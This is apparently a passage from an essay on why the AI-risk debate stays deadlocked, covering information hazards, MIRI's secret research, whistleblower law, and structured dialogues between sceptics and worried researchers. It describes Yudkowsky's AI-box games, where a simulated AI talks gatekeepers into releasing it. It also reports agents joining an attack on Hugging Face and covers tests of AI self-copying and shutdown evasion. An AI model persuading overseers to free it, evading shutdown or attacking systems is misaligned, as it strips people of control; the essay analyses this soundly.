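Cardiff University's *Am I in an echo chamber?* suggests judging a community by why it distrusts outsiders. A healthy community, such as medical research, excludes people who seem unreliable and admits anyone who shows enough knowledge. An echo chamber dismisses outsiders because they are outsiders, although it may develop a theory that makes this look justified. Yudkowsky's requirement that a peer be able to write *AGI Ruin* from scratch is hard to classify. He says some of his analysis is certainly mistaken, and that finding and fixing the mistakes takes the same ability as writing the list. A critic could therefore qualify in principle,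 but someone who thought most of the 43 points were wrong would never have written them, and would need another way to show they understood the subject.

### Telling insight from entrenchment

Some observations would be much more likely if long study brought insight than if it entrenched people, as the following table shows.

| Observation | Expected from insight | Expected from entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
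| Veterans look for flaws that somebody has planted in arguments for both sides | They find about as many on each side | They find far more in their opponents' arguments |
| Veterans write out the other camp's case | Members of that camp accept it as their own | Members of that camp say it misses the point |
| Worried and sceptical newcomers study the same material for a long time | Their estimates move closer together | Their estimates move further apart |
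| Groups that have never met rate the same arguments | They agree on which are weak | Each group follows its own teachers |
| Veterans revise their estimates as news arrives | Revisions go in both directions | Almost every event confirms what they thought |

The test with planted flaws would probably be the easiest of these to arrange. Kelly cites experiments in which people were much better at spotting a fallacy when they disbelieved the conclusion. If veterans of the AI dispute were no better than ordinary people at avoiding this bias, we should suspect that their long lists of refuted objections are one-sided. If they were much better, their claim to insight would be more credible.

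Long-standing sceptics should take the same tests. Someone who has called fears of AI absurd for twenty years also has a reputation to protect, and has had just as long to collect flaws in the arguments for danger. Some sceptics have studied those arguments closely, such as Robin Hanson, who has debated them with Yudkowsky since 2008. Others have spent their careers building AI systems and have read little about the risk. The second test would reveal this, since they could not state a case they had never learned.

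A randomised study could separate learning from selection. Researchers could recruit 300 technically educated people with no firm view and pay them to study part-time for a year. They would randomly assign 100 to study the risk arguments with worried teachers, 100 to study the same arguments with sceptical teachers, and 100 to study an unrelated subject. If individual estimates of the risk had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of ten points between two groups' averages. The researchers would have to question everyone again at the end, including those who dropped out.

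If the first two groups ended up with similar estimates that differed from the third group's, the arguments would probably be responsible. If each group's estimates ended up close to those of its teachers, the teachers' influence would probably be the cause. Anyone who objected that a year is too short, because the understanding takes ten, would have to explain why the first of those years should have no measurable effect.

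Fellowships in AI safety could run a cheaper version now. Many have more good applicants than places, so they could choose among the borderline candidates by lottery, then ask both those accepted and those rejected for their risk estimates two years later. That would show whether joining the field makes people more worried or whether worried people join it. To tell whether fellows changed their minds because of the arguments or because of the people around them, somebody would still have to find sceptics willing to teach.

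## Reasons withheld as dangerous or confidential

Some people in the dispute could explain their reasons in a minute but choose not to, because they think the explanation would be dangerous or because they promised an employer to keep quiet. They tell listeners only that they have reasons they cannot give. By contrast, someone who has studied the risk arguments for ten years can usually explain them to anyone with enough patience.

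### Information hazards

People usually presume that spreading knowledge is good. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) surveyed the exceptions, which he thought people easily overlook because they are subtler than physical threats. *Types of information hazards*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects his definitions. A data hazard is a set of specific details that creates a risk, such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk even without the details. An attention hazard arises when somebody draws attention to a dangerous idea that is already known.

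The type of hazard affects how much a person can safely tell a doubter. Someone who knows of a data hazard can often outline her argument and leave out only the details, but with an idea hazard the outline itself is dangerous. With an attention hazard, even saying that a danger exists could do harm. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that his group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about them. A person worried about drawing attention to a danger might say nothing, so the public may never hear about some well-founded fears.

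### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name, once kept most of its new results private by default. Nate Soares (2018) announced this policy, which he called "nondisclosed-by-default", in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. MIRI would release these results only if it explicitly decided to, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety.

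One of Soares's reasons for withholding research was that publishing it could be dangerous. MIRI hoped to develop a precise theory of how to aim a powerful AI system at a chosen task. Soares thought this theory might resemble interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that keeps track of rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster. In that case, MIRI should share it as widely as possible. But it might instead resemble probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, and publishing it could then help others build dangerous systems sooner. He thought it very difficult to predict which would happen.

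The same worry slowed the research. Researchers who expected to publish tended to hold back from pursuing an idea until they had worked out whether it could help make AI more capable, and they reported thinking more freely when everyone in the room had agreed to keep the discussion private. Soares also had reasons mostly unrelated to danger. Explaining half-formed ideas took time, and he doubted that outsiders would get much from them. He compared them to Michael Faraday's notes on electricity, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations. The policy therefore did not by itself show that MIRI had found something frightening.

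Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and raise money because outsiders could see less of its work, and it would get less criticism from other scientists. But he was optimistic about the research itself, writing that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research had largely failed, and that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. By early 2024 MIRI had put policy work and public communication ahead of technical research. It has published few details of what it tried. Ambitious research often fails even when it is done openly, so this case is weak evidence on whether secrecy was to blame. But a donor who had simply adopted MIRI's private optimism in 2018 would have been too hopeful.

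### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky had used secrecy for another purpose in his AI-box games. Some people believed that a superhuman AI would be safe on an isolated computer if it could only exchange text with a human gatekeeper, since the gatekeeper could always refuse to let it out. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a typed conversation with someone who was sure they could refuse. His web page on the games lists two, in March and July 2002. The players agreed in advance only to keep the conversation secret and to talk for at least two hours. Both gatekeepers let Yudkowsky out, though he would have paid $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if he had failed.

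In his later post *Shut up and do the impossible*, Yudkowsky quotes onlookers. One said that he could simply type "No" every few minutes while reading other web pages. Another suspected that the tests were fake, or that Yudkowsky was "some kind of evil genius". Yudkowsky played three more games, for much higher stakes, and won only the first.

Keeping the transcripts secret is defensible, because a reader would probably spot a weakness in the winning argument and decide that they would have resisted it. But a gatekeeper also has to resist arguments that nobody has thought of yet, and knowing one argument in advance would not protect against the others. Two people were sure they would keep the box closed, and both opened it, which shows that such confidence can be misplaced, whatever Yudkowsky said to them.

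We can't conclude much more without the transcripts. Yudkowsky may have found a weakness that a real AI could exploit, or he may have argued that a surprising result would make people take the danger seriously. That argument could persuade a gatekeeper who knew that no real AI was involved. Later players seem to have been more willing to publish a transcript when the gatekeeper won, so anyone who reads only the published ones will probably underestimate how often the AI player succeeds.

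### Confidentiality and the law

Most secrets at AI companies are probably commercial. In US law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because other people do not know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A better method of training models or detecting their misbehaviour could qualify. Employees usually sign non-disclosure agreements, which forbid them to reveal such information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even using only public information.

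Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, although refusing put at risk nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that OpenAI backed down only when the press covered the story. Vox reported in May 2024 that people who signed could not even admit that the agreement existed.

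Such agreements make silence hard to interpret. Suppose a former employee would stay silent 80% of the time if her company was careful and 20% of the time if it was reckless. Her silence then cuts the odds that it was reckless to a quarter of what they were. If an agreement would keep her silent in either case, we learn nothing from her silence. But outsiders who don't know about the agreement will still find her silence reassuring.

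In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies know far more than the public does about the risks of their systems and the quality of their safeguards, and that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked companies to permit criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with regulators and an independent body, and not to punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets.

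Ordinary whistleblower law did little for them because it protects people who report violations of the law, and the risks they feared were not illegal. Federal trade-secret law has a similar gap. It lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation.

California partly filled the gap with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. It protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. Its threshold for catastrophe is roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, which is far below the human extinction at issue in the wider dispute. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who could qualify. The final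 law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining engineer who happens to see an alarming result might well not be protected.

Congress has not yet passed an equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate in May of that year. It would cover current staff, former employees and contractors, and would protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes Grassley's attempt in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before new members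 take their seats in January.

New York's attorney general has invited people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through a confidential website, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. The public may still not learn of the concerns she receives.

Legal protection is also hard to enforce. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objection and accused her of discrimination, which she denied. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation, and that coworkers will be warier of speaking up. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that further firings at OpenAI in the autumn show the danger of letting AI companies oversee themselves.

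### What a listener should make of it

Suppose a researcher tells C, the listener with no insight of her own, "I have good reasons to expect an AI catastrophe, but I can't give them." C should ask how often people say this when they have good reasons and how often when they have none. If the figures are 80% and 40%, the remark doubles the odds that the researcher has good reasons. If they are 80% and 75%, the odds rise by only about 7%.

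C's estimate of catastrophe will move less than this. Suppose C starts at 10%, and thinks the researcher would have good reasons 60% of the time if a catastrophe was coming and 10% of the time if not. If C could confirm that the reasons were good, C's estimate would rise to 40%. But before the researcher spoke, C thought there was only a 15% chance that the researcher had good reasons. With the figures of 80% and 40%, the remark raises that chance to about 26%, and C's estimate of catastrophe to only about 14%. With 80% and 75%, C's estimate hardly moves from 10%.

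The remark is easy to make, and a person who is losing an argument has an obvious motive to make it. So C should find out whether the researcher mentioned her reasons before anyone pressed her, and how often she says such things about other subjects. C should also consider whether she is in a position to know a secret, since someone who tests unreleased models probably knows several, while a commentator who reads the same news as C may know none.

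The remark could even count against the researcher. Suppose people with good but dangerous reasons mention having them only 20% of the time, for fear of drawing attention to them, while people without good reasons make the same claim 40% of the time. Hearing the remark should then halve the odds that the researcher has such reasons.

The same arithmetic applies to an engineer who says his company can reliably control its models but he is not allowed to describe how. C may find this more believable because companies often have commercial secrets. But for the same reason, she should expect to hear it from many engineers whose method does not work.

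### How withholding biases the public record

A truthful report can mislead by what it leaves out. Zack Davis begins *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* with a coin that lands either heads two-thirds of the time or tails two-thirds of the time. Someone tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. If he chose those three tosses without looking at the results, his report multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 8. If he reports every head but no tails, the other seven tosses must have been tails, and the odds that the coin favours heads should fall to a sixteenth of their earlier value.

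Withholding can skew the public evidence about AI. Suppose laboratories learn 12 alarming facts and 12 reassuring ones, all equally important. They withhold half of the alarming facts as hazards and a quarter of the reassuring ones as trade secrets, so the public sees six alarming facts and nine reassuring ones. If the proportions were reversed, it would see nine alarming facts and six reassuring ones. Readers could correct for this if they knew the proportions, but nobody outside the laboratories knows them.

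Withholding information can make the public evidence look too reassuring or too alarming, and it is hard to say which bias is larger. A laboratory that finds that its model can help with a weapon will rightly keep the details to itself, and sceptics can then complain that nobody has shown them a concrete route to catastrophe. Worried people can likewise complain that nobody has a plan when a laboratory is hiding a good method of catching misbehaving agents from its competitors. Concern about hazards can also hide good news. On Soares's reasoning, MIRI might have hesitated to publish a theory that made powerful AI easier to control.

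*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an informed sender tried to influence a receiver by choosing which pieces of genuine evidence to show. The results fitted the main predictions of the paper's theory and suggested that selection was a more important distortion than concealment. So a company may mislead people more by publishing its ten best safety results out of a hundred than by refusing to publish any.

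Withholding can also narrow what a field thinks about. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts the lively public argument about AI alignment with the caution of people who work on biological risks. A biosecurity researcher quoted there says that some junior colleagues fixate on a "gospel" of a few ideas that seem approved and safe to think about. If those ideas were wrong, these colleagues would be less likely to find out.

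### Certifying a reason without revealing it

You can sometimes prove that you know something without revealing it. For example, you can convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, then shows them to you again and asks whether he swapped them. If you were guessing, you would have only about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row, so 20 correct answers show him that the balls differ without telling him the colour of either. Similarly, a researcher who knows how to defeat a model's safeguards can do it in front of the company without publishing the method. But nobody can demonstrate a future catastrophe, so most reasons for expecting one need some other kind of certification.

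An outside reviewer can read the confidential evidence and publish a verdict. METR examined how OpenAI's agents had behaved and reasoned in the attack on Hugging Face, and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. In October 2025 it agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4 sabotaging people's work, though it questioned parts of the argument. Such a review shows that someone outside the company found the evidence good enough, but not that the company showed the reviewer everything. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back may also be reluctant to write a harsh verdict.

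Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company over a long period, could see evidence that the company would not have thought, or wanted, to send them. Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them in September 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Outsiders would gain little from this if confidentiality agreements stopped the evaluators from reporting anything. To get around this, the evaluators could publish the same sentence every month, such as "We know of no serious risk that the company has kept from the public", for as long as they believed it. If they stopped, outsiders would know that something was wrong without learning any details. The company would have to agree in advance that it could not make them continue.

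Legislation could reduce the reviewers' dependence on the companies. The FRONTIER Act would require developers of the most capable models to submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A new government official could license those organisations (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). By 1 December, one of the bill's two main authors was reworking it to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin says that Anthropic had quietly circulated a rival draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring independent evaluations or incident reports.

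Someone with a secret can also publish a sealed prediction. She writes it down, adds a long string of random characters, and runs the whole text through a public formula that turns it into a short code. She publishes the code, which nobody can feasibly turn back into the text. When she later reveals the text, anyone can run it through the formula and check that the code matches. This proves that she had written the prediction by the date she published the code. Galileo did something similar in 1610, when he announced a discovery about Saturn as an anagram and explained it later.

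A sealed prediction does not show how many others its author sealed. Someone who wants to seem prophetic about ten yes-or-no questions could seal all 1,024 possible sets of answers and reveal only the one that turned out right. To prevent this, a registry could record how many predictions each person seals and require them to open every one. Hazardous reasons may never be safe to reveal, so a person who has them should also seal a harmless prediction that follows from them, such as how often a model will fail a certain test.

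A costly act, such as Coxon's resignation before he received any Anthropic shares, is good evidence that a person is sincere but much weaker evidence that he is right. The same goes for Kokotajlo, who refused to sign without knowing that he would eventually keep his equity. His refusal also left him free to explain what worried him, which was probably more useful to listeners.

### Reasons that nobody can criticise

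The most serious objection to relying on withheld reasons is that outsiders cannot criticize them. If a researcher publishes a bad argument, somebody will probably find the mistake, but if she keeps it to herself, she may go on believing it for years, and the few colleagues she tells may already agree with her. Soares admitted this when he listed the loss of outside feedback among the drawbacks of MIRI's policy.

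The early history of nuclear physics supports both sides. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor. The measurement was right, and keeping it from German physicists was probably wise. The following year the German physicist Walther Bothe also measured graphite, but his result wrongly suggested that it was unsuitable, and the German programme turned to another material. Historians disagree about how much his mistake mattered, but if the Americans had published, his colleagues would have had a good reason to check his result.

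A withheld reason may be correct, but we should usually trust it less than a similar one that has survived open criticism. People who withhold a reason can recover some of this trust by showing it to a capable opponent who agrees to keep it secret. Suppose a respected sceptic reads the researcher's evidence and moves from 1% to 5%. His odds have gone from 1 to 99 to 1 to 19, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 5.2. If C trusts his judgement, and he was reacting only to evidence that she has not already counted, she can apply the same ratio and go from 10% to about 37%, compared with the 14% she could reach on the researcher's word alone. C would also have learned of any mistake the sceptic found.

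Some people may say their reason is too dangerous to show to anyone, which could be true if a single careless reader could use it to do enormous harm. But if a researcher will not show her reason even to someone who shares her fears and has kept such secrets before, C should give more weight to the possibility that she has little to show.

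## What long dialogues between the camps failed to pass on

Most people in the AI dispute are willing to give their reasons, and some have spent weeks or months explaining them to opponents who were trying to understand. These dialogues changed very few minds, which suggests that time and goodwill are not enough to make private evidence public.

### Eight weeks in 2023

The most careful attempt took place in April and May 2023, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* calls it an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what would change their minds. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. All 11 had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament. The concerned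 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended or approved the experts among them.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this may be the most important century, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with a member of the other group, and the organisers asked them to summarise each other's views. Between calls they argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in if the tone became combative.

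Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. Splitting the difference would have put both at about 12.5%. The change in the sceptics' median was what we would expect if everything they read and heard in eight weeks had a combined likelihood ratio of 1.2. The strict definition does not explain the gap, because the groups also disagreed about the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, with a median of 32% among the concerned and 1% among the sceptics.

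Even the small change in estimates owed little to the dialogue. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like the result of an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. The peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* with the subtitle "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration".

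### Accurate summaries

At the end of the project, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong in a short time for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. The concerned participants named all three when they summarised the sceptics' case. The sceptics correctly summarised the concerned group's arguments that AI was improving faster than many people had predicted, that alignment is a hard problem, and that competition could make developers careless. Most members of each group were satisfied with the other's summary, though some complained that their opponents had misunderstood them.

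These answers make a simple misunderstanding unlikely. But people can summarize a view accurately without grasping what makes it convincing. A beginner can report that a chess master prefers White because the black king is exposed, without seeing why that matters more than Black's extra pawn. Rosenberg and colleagues allow for this possibility, saying that there may be a deeper level of understanding that takes longer to reach.

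The sceptics may not have absorbed the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. When the Forecasting Research Institute summarised the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader noticed that this argument was missing from the sceptics' version of the list. During the project, a concerned participant with the alias Teshi had explained that sceptics get a low probability of extinction by multiplying the chances of all the steps that lead to it, while concerned people get a low probability of survival by multiplying the chances of all the steps that lead to survival.

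Suppose a sceptic lists five steps that must all happen for AI to cause extinction, a concerned person lists five that must all happen for humanity to survive, and each step has a 70% chance. The sceptic gets a 17% chance of extinction, while the concerned person gets a 17% chance of survival and therefore an 83% chance of extinction. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but they differ about which outcome to expect if any step fails. A sceptic could repeat every argument the concerned camp makes about alignment and competition and still not see extinction as the default.

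At least one participant also held something back. Ume, from the concerned camp, thought that people could reach superhuman AI by cleverly combining existing methods, given enough computing power. Sceptics would want to know which methods, but Ume was "not comfortable with speculating in much more detail" in a relatively public setting. The sceptics had no way to tell whether Ume had a good idea or only a vague one.

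### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, most of them questions whose answers would be known by 2030. For the most promising ones, everyone estimated how likely a yes was and what they would then think about catastrophe. The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

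Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. Their example is Blake, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant who puts it at 22.9%. A yes would move Blake to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap. A no would move them to 0.196% and 19.4%, narrowing it a little. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the 5% using a 22% probability of a yes, a compromise between Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5%.

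The question closes none of the gap if we use Yael's own figure, because 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 is 22.7 points, the same gap they started with. We should expect this, since Blake hardly moves whatever happens and Yael, like Alice in the example about quantum computers, cannot expect evidence to move an estimate in a known direction. The 5% therefore depends on Yael being too confident of a yes, not on anything that both of them already accept.

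On some questions, even people in the same group disagreed about what an answer would mean. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten of the 22 participants would think catastrophe more likely and eight would think it less likely. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would be a sign of dangerous AI to come.

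After two months of conversation, the sceptics and the concerned group had not found anyone whose judgement both would trust. Each group's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, would halve their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. Gus, a sceptic, said of the alignment researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me", and saw no clear reason to follow them if they changed their minds.

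### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. They had no moderators, but they knew each other well. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI system might improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world. Hanson, who had once worked in AI research, expected improvements to come from many places and spread through the economy.

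Hanson compared self-improving AI with the work of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who hoped that better computer tools would help his team build still better ones, but whose team did not take over the world. The comparison astonished Yudkowsky. When Hanson asked whether he had completely failed to communicate, Yudkowsky replied that this should not be surprising, since they were disagreeing even though they both knew the theorems against agreeing to disagree. He thought it would be stranger if the cause were an intuition that was easy to put into words.

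Yudkowsky soon put some of it into words. He argued that Engelbart's tools helped people work but left their brains as they were, whereas an AI could improve the thing making the improvements. Hanson could follow this argument and still doubt that self-improvement would make so large a difference. He thought it far too easy to invent theories about unprecedented events, and wanted people to test a theory on familiar cases before applying it to remote ones. Yudkowsky recalled his surprise when Hanson once proposed checking Yudkowsky's ideas against past rates of economic growth, because it had never occurred to him that the ideas should yield numbers.

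Hanson probably lacked Yudkowsky's sense of which past events resembled the arrival of advanced AI. Yudkowsky looked to the origin of life and of human intelligence, and Hanson to farming and industry. It is much easier to list the resemblances between two events than to convey why some should count for more than others. Hanson also appealed to experience. Near the end, he wrote that the dispute seemed to depend on whether a long series of powerful insights into AI design remained to be found, and that he had looked at AI research and not seen one. A reader who had not spent years in the field could only take either his or Yudkowsky's word for it.

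### Ngo, Christiano and Yudkowsky in 2021

In 2021 MIRI published a series of long typed conversations between Yudkowsky and other researchers. Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, was worried about AI, as was Christiano. These were therefore debates within the concerned camp, but they went much the same way.

Ngo questioned Yudkowsky's claim that very capable AI systems would tend to pursue goals in a dangerous way. Yudkowsky based this partly on the theory of expected utility, which describes how an agent with consistent preferences chooses. He told Ngo that understanding the concept as he did would take homework exercises, which he did not know how to prescribe. The one exercise he suggested was to work out, a few dozen times, how to extract money from agents whose choices break the theory's rules.

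Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a dollar for each swap he likes. He starts with tea, pays for juice, then coffee, then tea, and ends up with the drink he started with and $3 less. Someone who has worked through fifty such cases may come to recognise at a glance that agents who do not waste their resources tend to act as if they had consistent goals, and this could well be a real skill that no summary conveys.

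But Ngo could have done all the exercises and kept his doubts, because they do not show that training produces agents of this kind or that the agents' goals would clash with ours. He asked what the theory had successfully predicted in advance. Yudkowsky answered that Ngo was treating the theory like Newton's theory of gravity, which led astronomers to Neptune, when it was more like probability theory, which nobody accepts because of a discovery like that. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but a claim about what real machines will do needs more support, and Ngo's request for predictions seems reasonable there.

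Christiano expected AI to transform the economy fairly gradually, with world output doubling over four years before it first doubled in one. Yudkowsky expected much less warning. Christiano pressed him for near-term questions on which they disagreed, but they struggled to find any, because Yudkowsky thought the end easier to foresee than the path to it. They eventually settled on one about the mathematical olympiad. An insight that is mainly about the end is hard to teach, even if it is correct, because there are few intermediate cases to show an opponent.

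### Agreeing on the words

"AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon slips out of human control. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change society slowly, as electricity did. In November 2025, contributors to the two works published a statement of their common ground. They agreed, among other things, that AI will matter at least as much as the internet, that nobody has solved alignment, and that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if somebody built it soon.

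Much of Kokotajlo and Narayanan's remaining dispute is therefore about when such AI will arrive, Growiec and Prettner's p₁. The two groups in 2023, by contrast, both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, but their estimates of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by then differed by a factor of more than 150. An argument about timing might have brought Kokotajlo and Narayanan closer together but done little to bring Blake and Yael closer.

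People can also sign the same sentence but understand it very differently. "Nobody has solved alignment" could describe an engineering problem that trial and error will solve, or one where the first serious error kills everyone. The signed statement is useful because it shows which sentences both sides accept, but it doesn't show how similarly they understand them.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of what leading optimists and pessimists said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, finds that they disagree mainly about causes and predictions, and less about morals. This agrees with the 2023 study and makes it less likely that the camps are divided simply by their values. But the analysis covers only the reasoning that speakers expressed, which may not be what led them to their opinions. A transcript would not include any evidence that a guest could not put into words.

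### Four explanations of the failure

The dialogues may have failed because people had evidence they could not share, started from different probabilities, had different standards for a good argument, or were defending what they wanted to believe. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they lead us to expect different things.

If unshareable evidence was the main obstacle, people should have been able to state their conclusions but not everything that supported them. Yudkowsky's replies to Hanson and Ngo fit this well. People who thought their opponents had such evidence should also have given some weight to their opponents' confidence, as Ben did with Ana's. This hardly happened in 2023, when each group could follow the other's case but still gave its opinions little weight. There may still have been hidden evidence, but few participants seem to have thought the other side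 had much of it.

People who differ only in their starting probabilities should agree on how strong each new piece of evidence is, so the same news should multiply everyone's odds by the same factor. The 2023 forecasts allow a rough test. One question asked whether by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it accepted. The median concerned participant would put the probability of catastrophe at 2% after a yes and about 24% after a no, so a yes rather than a no would divide the odds by 15. The median sceptic would put it at 0.10% either way. On the METR question, a yes rather than a no would multiply the median sceptic's odds by about 10 and the median concerned participant's by only about 1.1.

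These medians come from small groups, and the concerned participants disagreed about whether a yes from METR would be bad news, since some thought it would at least show that the tests worked. But the differences look too large to result from starting probabilities alone. Starting assumptions clearly mattered too. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group tended to assume that a more intelligent species tends to displace others. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, counting halved populations and widespread misery as well as extinction. The sceptics also saw a danger, then, but expected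 most of it to come much later.

Different standards for argument would explain why a theoretical solution impressed only one group and a practical demonstration mainly the other. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help people to forecast. Hanson and Ngo made a similar complaint when they asked for tests. But it is unclear whether the difference extends beyond AI. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute summary pointed out that if concerned people trust long arguments only on this subject, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory, while opponents can point to the past. In that case, concerned people would rely on long arguments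 because of their belief, so this reliance could not explain the belief. The institute could test whether the difference is specific to AI by asking both groups to judge long arguments about other subjects.

The evidence for motivated reasoning comes mostly from the 2022 tournament, where four months of discussion had also failed to bring the sides together. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that people who were strongly worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people were about the long term. Karger and colleagues think we should expect this pattern if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when events won't soon prove them wrong. But we should also expect it from people who sincerely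 believe that the danger will arrive late and suddenly, so it is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it first appears.

People on both sides had reasons to resist changing their minds. A reader of the institute's summary observed that if AI safety researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster would lose little by raising their estimate from 0.1% to 2%. That seems true of most superforecasters, though some may take pride in not falling for dramatic predictions. Yet every concerned participant who changed their estimate in 2023 moved towards the sceptics, and both groups summarised their opponents fairly, which suggests that neither was mainly defending a cause.

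The records fit best with the camps having different standards and different assumptions about how the world usually changes. But the standards may themselves rest on evidence that is hard to share. A superforecaster who distrusts long arguments has probably seen many of them fail and forgotten most of the details, as Sosa would expect. An AI researcher who trusts them may have spent ten years watching doubters underestimate the field. Neither could convey that experience in 80 hours. It is higher-order evidence about which kinds of reasoning to rely on. We can check it more easily than a hunch about catastrophe, because both kinds of reasoning have track records on many other questions.

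### Whether a repeat would go the same way

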